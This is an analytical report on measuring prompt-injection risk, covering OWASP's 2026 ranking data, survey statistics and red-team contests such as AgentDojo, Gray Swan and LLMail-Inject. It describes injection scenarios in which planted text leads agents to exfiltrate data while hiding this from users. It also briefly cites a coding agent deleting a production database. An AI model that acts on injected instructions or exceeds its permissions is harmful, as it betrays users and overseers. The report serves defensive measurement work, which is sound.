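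Users can filter most of this out, since the dataset has separate fields for real-world events, the attack vector and the impact. Merged entries are harder to separate. The software combines entries that share a CVE number, a source identifier or a web address, or that have similar titles and dates within a year of each other. If one entry matches a second and the second matches a third, all three become one. This removes repeated reports of one event, but if thieves robbed two companies through the same flaw and both entries cited its CVE number, the dataset would count one incident.

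### OWASP's 7,714 incidents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, used records like these to help rank the risks of language model applications. OWASP (2026) released the resulting Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. Earlier editions relied on a vote among hundreds of practitioners.

For the 2026 list, the project gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Its staff and volunteers then built classifiers to sort the records by risk. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that 6,639 records had enough detail to sort.

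The practitioners' vote counted for 75% of the final ranking and the incident data for 25%. In Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, the project leads explain that they didn't want "one noisy year of data" to overturn the practitioners' judgement. The incident data was still enough to move a risk up or down where it differed sharply from the vote.

| Risk | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 | Role in an attack |
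|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 | 1 | Entry point |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Private or secret data leaks out | 2 | 2 | Impact |
| Excessive agency | The system has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs | 6 | 3 | Amplifier |
| Supply chain | An outside model, dataset or package is unsafe | 3 | 4 | Entry point |
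| Data and model poisoning | Somebody corrupts the data a model learns from or retrieves | 4 | 5 | Entry point |
| Unbounded consumption | Requests run up costs or exhaust capacity | 10 | 6 | Impact |
| Misinformation | People or software act on false output | 9 | 7 | Impact |
| Hidden context exposure | Outsiders extract the system prompt or other hidden text | 7 | 8 | Amplifier |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Faults in the search index that supplies documents to the model | 8 | 9 | Amplifier |
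| Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 | 10 | Amplifier |

The roles in the last column come from OWASP's diagram, which DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes. The diagram has three rings, with the ways into a system on the outside, the weaknesses that make an attack worse in the middle, and the final damage at the centre. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) adds that risks in the middle ring can belong to more than one ring. Excessive agency, for instance, can also be an entry point.

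Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk in OWASP's top ten for the third edition in a row. On incident data alone, it would not have made the list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, even though OWASP's definition is broad and includes jailbreaking. Voters placed misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data and rose two places on the list. The vote and the data largely agreed on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency.

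Weighting the vote at 75% and the incident data at 25% doesn't clearly explain why injection stayed first. If OWASP had averaged ranks, injection would have scored at least 3.5, because it ranked 1 in the vote and 11 or lower in the data. Disclosure would have scored about 2, if it came second in both, and would have taken first place. ReversingLabs reports that the weighting determined every final position. If so, OWASP must have combined scores rather than ranks, and injection must have led the vote by a wide margin. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, quotes OWASP's document at length and gives a different account. It says injection stayed first mainly because of OWASP's explanation for the low incident count, which sounds more like a judgement than a calculation.

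Errors in sorting the records could also have affected the ranks. OWASP's classifiers have the same base-rate problem as an injection detector. If 50 of the 6,639 records involved injection and a classifier wrongly assigned 1% of the others to it, the total would more than double, to about 116. A classifier that missed injections would lower the total. Evaluating the incident ranking therefore requires the classifiers' error rates for each risk.

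The 1,075 records that lack enough detail, 14% of the corpus, may not be a random subset either, because a vendor that has just fixed an injection flaw has a reason not to publish how the attack worked.

### Why the record contains so few injections

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If so, the public record understates a risk that companies are spending money to contain. Some accounts treat the defense effect as established fact. Invicti writes that low incident counts mean "the defenses are working", and DCOD credits the filters companies have put in front of their models.

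Incident data can't establish that defences are keeping the number of incidents low, because they contain no record of the attacks that defences stopped. Company logs could support this explanation if they showed frequent attempts that mostly fail. So could a comparison between companies, if those with weak defences suffered more compromises than similar companies with strong ones. Without such evidence, the explanation is too flexible, because its supporters can read a low count as good defence and a high count as proof of danger.

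The effect would also have to be much stronger for injection than for other risks. Companies work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive data too, yet these leaks still rank high in the incident data. OWASP's explanation needs a reason for this difference, which could be that many leaks are accidents that no filter for attacks would stop.

Another possible explanation is that the records describe outcomes instead of causes. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column on the OWASP list by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, quotes an example from OWASP's entry on prompt injection. An attacker plants text in an issue tracker or support ticket, and a user's assistant reads it and uses the user's permissions to copy out private code or a database. In OWASP's scheme, prompt injection is the entry point, excessive agency increases the damage, and sensitive information disclosure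 is the result. If a report says only that an assistant leaked a database, a classifier will probably file it under disclosure.

The same thing can happen in vulnerability records. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* gives the example of a flaw in OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent whose output could redefine the limits of its sandbox. An attacker would presumably use injected text to get the agent to produce that output, but the CVE record describes the flaw that OpenAI could fix, which was in the sandbox.

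The ranking fits this explanation fairly well. The risks reported to rank high in the incident data are disclosure, misinformation and excessive agency, and OWASP's diagram presents none of them mainly as an entry point. Misinformation fits less well than the others, because it usually needs no attacker and would remain common however OWASP coded the causes. It may instead rank high because the incident data draws on an AI-harm database, which would contain many cases of models getting things wrong.

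Non-disclosure could also explain part of the gap. A user who receives a false answer can post a screenshot, but a company whose assistant leaked its email has little reason to tell anyone who doesn't already know. Reporting laws don't necessarily make such incidents public. Help Net Security lists a four-hour deadline for major incidents under DORA, the EU's rules for financial companies, and a 24-hour early warning under NIS2, its wider cybersecurity law. These reports go to the authorities, who don't have to publish them, and whether a company must report depends on how serious the incident was, not on whether injected text caused it. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) describes Europe's newest reporting deadline, which began in September 2026, as "aimed elsewhere".

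Some victims may never learn of an attack, because a hijacked agent uses its owner's account and tools, and the theft may look like ordinary work. Suppose an investigator finds that an assistant sent a spreadsheet to an outside address. Without a record of the text the assistant had read, the investigator may conclude that the user sent it or that the model made a mistake. A database may then list the incident as disclosure or excessive agency instead of prompt injection, so poor detection can also add to the miscoding.

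Finally, there may have been few serious attacks to record. Both Common Crawl scans found few attempts at data theft. Criminals who can already get in with stolen passwords may see no need for a less reliable method. A low incident count would then be accurate for the period it covers, and the practitioners' vote would be a forecast. Advait Patel, an engineer, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incident data show what has caused harm.

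These explanations could all be true, but they call for different checks. Miscoding is the easiest to investigate, because OWASP already has the records. Reviewers could randomly sample the disclosure and excessive-agency cases and record the cause and result of each separately. If many began with injected text, good defences could not fully explain the low rank, since those attacks got past the defences and were recorded in the incident database. If almost none did, reviewers would have to look outside the corpus, at company logs and confidential incident reports. Until someone does this, the low rank is weak evidence both for good defences and for a small risk.

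### Six of ten risks for agents

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, from June 2026, maps prompt injection to six of the ten risks in OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, according to Help Net Security. This seems to differ from the finding of OWASP's other team, which two months later found injection so rare among its incidents that it would have missed the top ten.

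The two findings measure different things. The agentic report's mapping shows that injection can contribute to six of the ten risks, but not how often it does. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, with 100 under each risk. If injection caused five incidents under each of the six risks, it would account for 3% of all incidents. If it caused every incident under those six, the mapping would be the same, but the share would be 60%.

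The lists also have different scopes. The LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application. The project leads say the risk "moves to the OWASP Agentic Top 10" once the model becomes an actor with its own tools and memory. Injection is most damaging in these systems, so some of the worst cases may belong on the agentic list, though the two lists overlap because excessive agency also appears on the LLM list.

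Help Net Security's headline claim that injection drives "most" agentic security failures is stronger than the mapping supports. Several cases in the article started in other ways. Attackers put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use, after stealing the token for publishing it. The publisher of a package called postmark-mcp released fifteen clean versions before adding a line that stole data. A Replit coding assistant deleted a production database in 2025 with no attacker involved. OWASP includes the Replit case because an attacker could have exploited the same permissions through injection. That is a good reason to restrict the permissions, but it doesn't make the deletion an injection incident.

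The report also counts security advisories for 53 agent projects, 28 of them coding agents. The workflow platform n8n has the most, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22, AutoGPT with 15, Dify with 13 and Roo-Code with 11. An advisory announces a flaw in one product and may have nothing to do with injection. A project can also have many advisories because many people examine its code and its maintainers publish the flaws found, so n8n's 57 are not evidence that attackers succeed against it more often than against a project with none.

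## Reading survey figures

Surveys can find out about incidents that never enter a public database, because a security chief may admit in an anonymous questionnaire what the company wouldn't tell a journalist. But the answers depend on what the respondent knows and remembers, and the people running the survey can rarely check them.

### Four things a survey can measure

| What it measures | Typical question | What a "yes" establishes |
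|---|---|---|
| Concern | Does this threat worry you, or is it growing? | The respondent's opinion |
| Exposure | Do your staff use AI tools? | There is something to attack |
| Believed experience | Has your organisation had an attack? | The respondent thinks so |
| Confirmed loss | What loss did your investigators document? | A cost with records behind it |

Concern and exposure can both be high even when there are no attacks. OWASP's practitioner vote measured concern, as did the research company Gartner (2026) when its analysts named "AI application compromise" as one of four critical threats. Whether respondents believe they have been attacked is closer to a count of attacks, but a "yes" could refer to anything from a blocked attempt to a stolen database.

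### Six checks

Six questions, in this order, help to establish what a survey figure means.

1. Who answered? A head of security may know of incidents that a chief executive has never heard of.
2. How did the pollster recruit them? Cynet (2026), a security vendor, gives a margin of error of ±3% for a survey of 1,200 security staff. That is right for a random sample of 1,200, but it doesn't cover the error that arises if people who had suffered attacks were keener to take part.
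3. What was the exact question? In a survey by the training organisation SANS, 78% of organisations had seen "confirmed or suspected" AI-enabled attacks. These are attacks carried out with AI, which need not target an AI system, and a suspicion was enough.
4. What period did it cover? More organisations will have had an incident in two years than in one.
5. Could the respondent know the answer? Recognising an injection usually takes a record of what the system read and what it did next.
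6. Who paid? TechInformed points out that Proofpoint sells the kind of security product that its own survey makes look necessary. That doesn't make the answers false, but a seller chooses the questions and the headline.

### Gartner's 32%

Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia/Pacific between March and May 2025. Of these, 32% said their organisation had experienced an attack on AI applications that "leveraged the application prompt" in the previous 12 months. Gartner's press release doesn't include the full question or describe how respondents were recruited.

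If the 302 were a random sample, the 95% margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.32 × 0.68 / 302) = 0.053, or about 5 percentage points

The true share of leaders who would say yes would then probably be between 27% and 37%. The margin doesn't cover mistaken answers or a skewed sample, and either could cause a larger error than chance.

The survey's wording is also broad. Gartner's example is an attacker who writes prompts to make a model produce biased or malicious output, which fits direct injection and jailbreaking better than instructions planted in an email. A company could truthfully answer yes if one customer had tried to make its chatbot swear. The figure is a share of organisations, so a company with one attempt counts the same as a company with 10,000. Readers can't add this figure to the 29% who reported an attack on their generative AI infrastructure, because some organisations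 may have reported both.

Gartner sells advice to security leaders, and the release directs clients to a longer report, so the company may benefit from alarming readers. But it recommends targeted measures over "sweeping changes", which is not the most alarming reading of its data.

The figure became more specific when it was repeated. In a text on the Cloud Security Alliance website, the security company Darktrace gives 32% as the share of organisations "that reported an AI prompt injection attack". The text credits its findings to Darktrace's own annual report, but its 62% figure for deepfake attacks also matches Gartner's, so the numbers probably come from Gartner's survey.

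### The World Economic Forum's 87%

A figure from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) now appears in articles about prompt injection. The survey asked whether people thought each of seven cyber risks had "increased, decreased or stayed the same" over the past year. For "AI vulnerabilities", 87% chose increased and 13% were neutral. The question measures concern. It doesn't mention prompt injection or ask about the respondent's own organisation.

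It is unclear what respondents understood by "AI vulnerabilities". On a separate question about their main security concern with generative AI, 30% of the chief executives chose data leaks and 28% chose the growing capabilities of attackers. Only 15% chose the technical security of the AI systems themselves, the option closest to prompt injection.

The retellings drift away from the question in several steps:

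| Where the 87% appears | What it has become |
|---|---|
| Survey question | People who think AI vulnerabilities increased |
| Text of the same report | People who identified them as "the fastest-growing cyber risk" |
| Press release | People who "experienced rising AI-related vulnerabilities" |
| Deccan Herald | Asia-Pacific organisations that experienced them |
| Bizcommunity | People who named AI vulnerabilities, "including prompt injection", as a fast-growing risk |

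The World Economic Forum made the first change itself. More respondents saw an increase in AI vulnerabilities than in any other risk, but it did not ask them how large the increase was, so fraud, for which 77% saw an increase, could have grown faster. Its press release, *New Report* (2026), made the next change by presenting opinion as experience. The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald did the same, and Bizcommunity's *Prompt injection emerges as AI's new phishing threat* added prompt injection. The original report discusses prompt injection in a box about AI agents, but that passage is unrelated to the 87% figure.

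The World Economic Forum describes its sample in some detail. It received 873 responses between 25 August and 1 October 2025 and kept 804, from 92 countries. These included 316 chief information security officers (CISOs), 105 chief executives and 123 other senior executives. The sample also included academics and people from civil society, who can reasonably say whether a risk seems to be growing, but many of them would have little first-hand knowledge of attacks on a company. The World Economic Forum also thanks groups such as the Cloud Security Alliance for contributing to the survey. If these groups passed the survey to their members, the sample probably over-represents people who already follow the subject.

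### NASCIO's 82%

In summer 2025, the US National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) surveyed 51 state and territory CIOs, the officials who run government IT. For *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025), NASCIO asked them, "Are employees in the CIO organization using GenAI tools in their daily work?" Yes answers rose from 53% a year earlier to 82%, which must be 42 of the 51 respondents.

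In the survey, 42 of 51 CIOs (82%) said employees in their offices use generative AI. This figure measures exposure, and Help Net Security cited it as evidence of adoption in an article on prompt injection, correctly attributing the answers to CIOs. But Route Fifty's *Generative AI’s state government use ticks up* (2025) reported that 82% of employees in these offices use generative AI. A CIO could answer yes even if only a few employees used it. If a tenth of the staff used it in each of the 42 offices and nobody did in the other nine, and all 51 offices were the same size, about 8% of employees would use it.

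Sampling error hardly matters here because the 51 CIOs surveyed make up most of the group being studied. The bigger limitation is that use alone is a rough measure of exposure to prompt injection. An agent that reads incoming email gives a stranger far more opportunity to insert instructions than an employee asking a chatbot to polish a memo does.

### Surveys of experienced incidents

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and GLG, a company that connects clients with paid experts, ran a newer survey in March 2026, also with 302 respondents. BCG asked respondents which AI-related threats their organisation had "experienced" and how serious the impact was. That is closer to an incident count than the World Economic Forum's question, but respondents still decide what counts as a threat or a significant impact.

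One BCG slide compares the impact of threats with companies' adoption of security controls, based on 70 people's answers to one question. For a share near 50%, the margin of error is about 12 points. If the 70 split evenly into three groups by level of adoption, the margin for each group would be about 20 points. Even a large difference between the groups wouldn't show that the controls worked or failed, since some companies buy controls because they have just been attacked.

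Other surveys of incidents have produced shares from 15% to over 99%. The AI security company Lakera published the *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), and NeuralTrust, another vendor, published *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026). The risk consultancy Kroll asked about a two-year period. Security Boulevard's *Vorlon Survey* (2026) describes a poll of 500 US chief information security officers by Vorlon, which sells security for software that companies rent over the internet (SaaS).

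| Survey | What counts as a yes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera | A security incident related to generative AI in the past year | 15% |
| NeuralTrust | A breach related to an AI agent | 1 in 5 |
| Vorlon | A security incident involving AI agents | 1 in 3 |
| Kroll | A security incident involving AI applications or models in two years | 76% |
| Vorlon | Any SaaS or "AI ecosystem" incident in 2025 | 99.4% |

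The two Vorlon rows come from the same 500 people, so the difference between them comes entirely from the question. None of the five shares measures the rate of prompt injection. Lakera and NeuralTrust name injection among the most common causes or types, but they group it with data leakage or exposure.

### Why rare events look common

Suppose attackers hit 2% of 1,000 organisations, and all 20 correctly report it. If 5% of the other 980 wrongly report an attack, that adds 49 false reports. The survey figure is then 6.9%, more than three times the true share, and 71% of the reports are wrong. Mistaken respondents have the same effect here as false alarms do in the prevalence correction for detectors.

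A respondent may wrongly answer yes without lying, by remembering an attack from before the period in question or counting a test by the company's own staff. Vague categories make this worse, as Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argued in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). They give the example of someone who tried to report a $999,999 theft of intellectual property in a survey about identity theft.

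Victims may also be more willing to respond. If half of all victims answer a survey but only a tenth of everyone else does, a true rate of 2% will appear as about 9%, even if every answer is honest. Florêncio and Herley suspect this bias in a 2007 Gartner survey of phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. The survey's estimate of the share of people who fell victim was about ten times higher than estimates made without surveys. A larger sample wouldn't correct either problem, because the same errors would occur at the same rate.

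### How one answer can add billions to a loss total

Estimates of total losses are even more fragile. If a survey of 1,000 people stands for a population of 200 million, each respondent represents 200,000 people. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the national total.

Florêncio and Herley cite a 2006 survey of identity theft by the US Federal Trade Commission, with about 4,900 respondents. The Commission discarded two answers that would have added $37.3 billion to an estimate of $15.6 billion. Errors of this kind don't cancel out, because people can exaggerate a loss by any amount but can't report one below zero.

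Even honest answers can produce an unreliable total, because a few victims suffer most of the losses. The total changes enormously depending on whether a representative sample happens to include one of them. Florêncio and Herley recommend comparing the mean loss with the median (the loss of the middle victim), and would discard any loss estimate that comes without a median or some other measure of concentration. In the Gartner phishing survey, the mean was $857 and the median $200, a sign that a few large answers dominated.

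Kroll reports that AI-related incidents cost 27% of organisations more than $1 million. An extreme answer distorts a percentage like this less than it would a total, since a respondent who claims $500 million counts no more than one who claims $2 million. But the losses are still self-reported, and confirming them would require invoices, insurance claims or an investigator's findings.

### Organisations that can't see attacks

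Surveys can also understate attacks. A company that doesn't log what its AI systems read and do may suffer a theft and report none because it doesn't know about it. In NeuralTrust's survey, 65% of organisations monitor what their agents do. If only those organisations can detect a breach, the 20% of all organisations that report one would make up 31% of those that monitor. If breaches were equally common among the rest, another 11% of all organisations would have had one without knowing.

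Missed attacks and false reports can cancel out in a survey's total. Suppose 100 of 1,000 organisations were attacked, but only half of them know it, and 5% of the other 900 wrongly say they were attacked. The survey reports 95 attacks, or 9.5%, close to the true 10%. But 45 of those 95 organisations were not attacked, and 50 real victims are missing. Anyone who used the answers to work out which industries or defences were most at risk would be studying many of the wrong organisations.

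Better questions reduce both errors. A survey can offer "don't know" as an answer and ask those who say yes which system was involved, what it did and how they found out. It can also report results separately for organisations that keep logs.

### What surveys can still show

Surveys are most reliable on things respondents know first-hand, such as whether their organisation has a process for checking AI tools before using them. The World Economic Forum asked the same question two years in a row and found that the share with such a process rose from 37% to 64%. However, the sample also grew, from 321 qualified participants in *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) to 804 the next year. The 27-point rise has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is too large to be sampling noise, but a different mix of organisations could explain part of it.

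The rise from 53% to 82% in NASCIO's survey is better evidence of change because the survey covers nearly the same governments each year. But NASCIO counted 21 changes of state CIO between the start of 2024 and the 2025 survey, and a new CIO may judge the same office differently.

Trends in reported attacks are harder to interpret. In the example with 1,000 organisations, a doubling of the true rate from 2% to 4% would raise the reported rate only from 6.9% to 8.8%, and with samples of that size the difference could easily be chance. Now suppose the true rate stays at 2% and the survey wording doesn't change, but news coverage makes people readier to blame prompt injection for odd behaviour, and the share who wrongly say yes rises from 5% to 8%. The reported rate would rise to 9.8%, a bigger increase than from the doubling of the true rate.

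## Running and reading red-team tests

In a red-team test, testers attack the system themselves, so they know when each attack happened and can check what the system did, whereas survey respondents often have to guess. But because testers choose the attacks, their results show how the system handles those attacks, not how often anyone attacks it outside the test.

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack meets a stated condition. That rate depends on the system tested, the attacker's knowledge and resources, the scenarios, the success condition, the judge and the number of tries.

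### The system and the attacker

Testers can attack a bare model or a finished product, which may add filters, confirmation prompts and limits on tools. A developer who wants to know whether training worked will test the model alone, while a customer needs results for the product. VentureBeat reports results with and without safeguards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts, even without safeguards. A buyer who saw only the coding result would greatly underestimate how often attacks succeed when the same model operates a screen.

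The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break AI agents for prize money. Its contests have mostly used simulated environments, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a newer three-week bug bounty against "production agent harnesses". A harness is the software that turns a model into an agent, so this bounty should come closer to testing what customers use.

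An attacker's knowledge also affects the result. In the Gray Swan contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), contestants saw the whole conversation leading up to the injection and were told exactly which action to cause. A stranger who emails a company normally knows neither. The researchers therefore call their success rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. But the rates also include beginners' failed attempts, so a skilled attacker could well do better than the average.

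The attacker's budget covers time, computing power and the number of tries. Each try is more useful when the attacker gets feedback, because seeing the agent's reply can help explain why an attack failed. An attacker who plants text on a web page may never find out whether an agent read it.

### Scenarios, success conditions and judges

A scenario usually combines an ordinary task for the agent, a place where the attacker can put text, and a harmful action the attacker wants the agent to take. The average success rate depends on the mix of scenarios. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, 4.8% of attempts succeeded against agents with tools for tasks such as shopping and finance, 3.1% against agents that operate a screen, and 2.5% against coding agents. Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks that build up across sessions, such as the slow corruption of an agent's memory.

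A stricter definition of success can halve the measured attack success rate. Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply gave no sign of it in about 53% of those cases, so the published success rate is 8.5%. The 16% figure is more relevant to someone worried about stolen data, because the data has been stolen whether or not the reply reveals it.

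Judging whether an attack succeeded is easiest when code can check the outcome, for example whether the agent sent an email to a particular address. Judging a reply usually takes a language model. Dziemian and colleagues used a model to score replies from 0 to 10 and set the pass mark at 7, based on earlier contests, without tuning it on their own data. A judge's mistakes matter most when successes are rare. If 0.5% of attacks succeed and the judge wrongly counts 0.5% of the failures as successes, the measured success rate is about 1%, twice the true rate.

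### AgentDojo and runs without an attack

AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, has become the standard benchmark for prompt injection against agents. It simulates four environments, including an office suite and a Slack workspace. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and places the attacker's instruction in data the agent's tools can return, such as an email or a file. Code then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The share of user tasks completed measures the system's utility, and the share of attacker goals achieved is the attack success rate. Testers need both measures because an agent that does nothing would score perfectly on security.

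However, the injected text reaches the model only if the agent opens the poisoned item. If the agent answers the user using another email, or crashes first, the model never receives the attack that the tester configured.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, avoided this problem by labelling exposure separately from compromise. They marked a turn as exposed if the latest tool result contained injected text. They configured an attack in all their AgentDojo runs with the open model GLM-5.2, but only 16–25% of turns were exposed, depending on the subset. To find the share of runs without an attack, a tester has to count the runs in which no turn was exposed. The percentage of exposed turns isn't enough, because a run has several turns. If one turn in five were exposed in every run, the figure would be 20%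 even though every run contained an attack.

The difference can reverse a comparison. Suppose two agents each go through 1,000 runs:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which it opens the poisoned item | 600 | 300 |
| Runs in which the attack succeeds | 60 | 45 |
| Success rate per run | 6% | 4.5% |
| Success rate per exposed run | 10% | 15% |

Agent B looks safer per run but is more likely to obey an injection it reads. The rate per run is still useful if B avoids poisoned items by design, because avoiding them is real protection. It is misleading if B reads fewer injections only because it fails to finish its tasks, in which case its utility should be low.

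The same mistake can distort tests of filters. If a tester labels all 1,000 of agent A's runs as attacks, a filter that catches every injection will appear to miss 40% of attacks, because no injection reached the filter in 400 of the runs.

### Three public competitions

Public competitions collect far more varied attacks than a benchmark's authors could write themselves. These are three of the largest:

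| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | LLMail-Inject | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Gray Swan, UK AI Security Institute | Microsoft and others | Gray Swan, with government institutes and AI labs |
| Target | 22 models in 44 scenarios | An email assistant with defences | 13 models in 41 scenarios |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 839 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 461,640 | 271,588 |
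| Successes | Over 62,000 | About 3,000 in the first phase | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 0.8% in the first phase | 3.2% |

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a red-teaming competition that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Contestants tried to make agents leak private data, take forbidden actions, produce banned content or adopt goals that conflicted with their instructions. They could type attacks into the chat or plant them in outside data. AI judges made the first decision, and human experts could review appeals. Contestants had reason to appeal only rejections, so the remaining errors probably inflate the count of successful attacks.

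Attacks succeeded at least once against every model for every kind of target behaviour. The published success rate is 12.7%, well above the 3.4% in the table, because Zou and colleagues divided by user sessions instead of attempts. If they pooled all sessions, the figures imply about 490,000 sessions with three or four attempts each. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. The comparison isn't controlled, because contestants chose where to focus their effort and one of the four categories has no figure for indirect attacks.

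*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) tested a more complete chain of events by having contestants send an email to a simulated assistant. An attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences missed it, and the model sent a message with the right content to the right address. Code could check each of these steps. Contestants knew which defences they faced and learned which steps had succeeded, but couldn't see the model's reply.

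The first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, drew about 371,000 submissions. The assistant retrieved 362,000 of the submitted emails, and the defences missed 180,000 of those. Of the missed emails, 7,200 got the model to call the email tool, 6,100 got it to use the address the attacker wanted, and 3,000 also got it to include the content the attacker wanted. The defences flagged another 21,400 emails that got the model to do all three, so they stopped about seven out of eight attacks that would otherwise have worked.

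Dziemian and colleagues' contest is Gray Swan's successor to the Agent Red Teaming Challenge. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants still succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 main scenarios (35%) against Opus, and in all 37 against Gemini. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan first held the contest in the last quarter of 2025 and has repeated it several times since, most recently in August 2026.

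### What the submission totals measure

The number of submissions to a red-teaming contest doesn't measure how common real attacks are, because it depends on the prize money, the length of the contest and the patience of the contestants. In LLMail-Inject, submissions fell 75%, from 370,724 in the first phase to 90,916 in the second, but the second phase was shorter, had 24 challenges instead of 40, and attracted fewer new teams. The 1.8 million attempts in the first Gray Swan contest come to about 900 per person, in simulations where failed attempts had no consequences.

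The number of successful attacks also depends on how much effort attackers put in. Dziemian and colleagues found groups of nearly identical successful attacks. The largest group contained 63 submissions, all written by one contestant, that worked in 21 scenarios and against 9 models. Without that contestant's submissions, several models would have looked slightly safer.

Success rates don't fully correct for this, because effort affects the denominator too. A contestant can lower the rate by trying 500 small variations on a failing attack, or raise it by copying a working attack into every scenario. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, participants tried an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions, but 3.2% of all attempts. Neither figure estimates the chance that a hostile email will work against a company's assistant.

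Abdelnabi and colleagues propose the team success rate, which is the share of teams attempting a challenge that eventually solved it. Each team counts once, however often it tries. In a challenge to steal a profit figure from another email, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, 60% of teams beat a text classifier, but only 17% beat all the defences together. These rates still depend on which teams chose to try, but they show what a determined attacker can do much better than the share of submissions that succeeded, which was 0.8%.

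Teams made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against the classifier, and 506 against a language model that judged each email. Both averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate the effort an attacker should expect to need. The standard deviation for the classifier was 426, so a few teams needed very many tries and a typical team probably needed fewer than 89.

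### From one try to a hundred

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. But the average success rate is also 1% if attacks always succeed in 1% of scenarios and never succeed in the rest. In that case, repeating an attack in the same scenario doesn't help, so the chance of succeeding in a randomly chosen scenario is still 1% after 100 tries.

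Published results tend to fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark:

| Tries | Measured | Expected if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

At 10 tries, the measured success rate is close to what it would be if the tries were independent, but at 100 it is far below that. By then, attacks have already succeeded in the easy scenarios, and almost all the attacks in the test fail in many of the remaining ones. Testers therefore have to measure the rate for 100 tries rather than calculate it from the rate for one.

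In reports, "15 attempts" can mean one attack run 15 times or 15 different attacks. Model outputs are partly random, so the same attack can fail once and succeed the next time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, some failed, though the success rate was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models. Repeating one attack measures this randomness, while running different attacks also measures how varied the attacker's ideas are.

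### Zero successes

When no attack succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper confidence bound of roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/129, or 2.3%, so the agent could still fail in up to about 23 of 1,000 such scenarios.

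The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. Suppose a tester runs 20 attacks ten times each and all 200 runs fail. Counting every run as a trial gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate. But for the success rate of new attacks, the tester has only 20 trials, so the bound is 15%. That bound covers only new attacks of the same kind. If all 20 were written in English, it doesn't cover attacks in Chinese. The rule also doesn't apply to attacks designed to get around the defence.

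### Attackers that adapt

In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack based on the particular defence and its earlier responses. A benchmark of fixed, old attacks doesn't include these revisions, so a defence may score well on it and then fail against a person. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks in their 2025 study of twelve defences, some with reported attack success rates near zero. In LLMail-Inject, both attackers and defenders could adapt. The organisers strengthened the defences after the first phase, and nobody in the second phase beat all of them together on GPT-4o-mini. Because the organisers changed many things at once, the result doesn't show which change helped.

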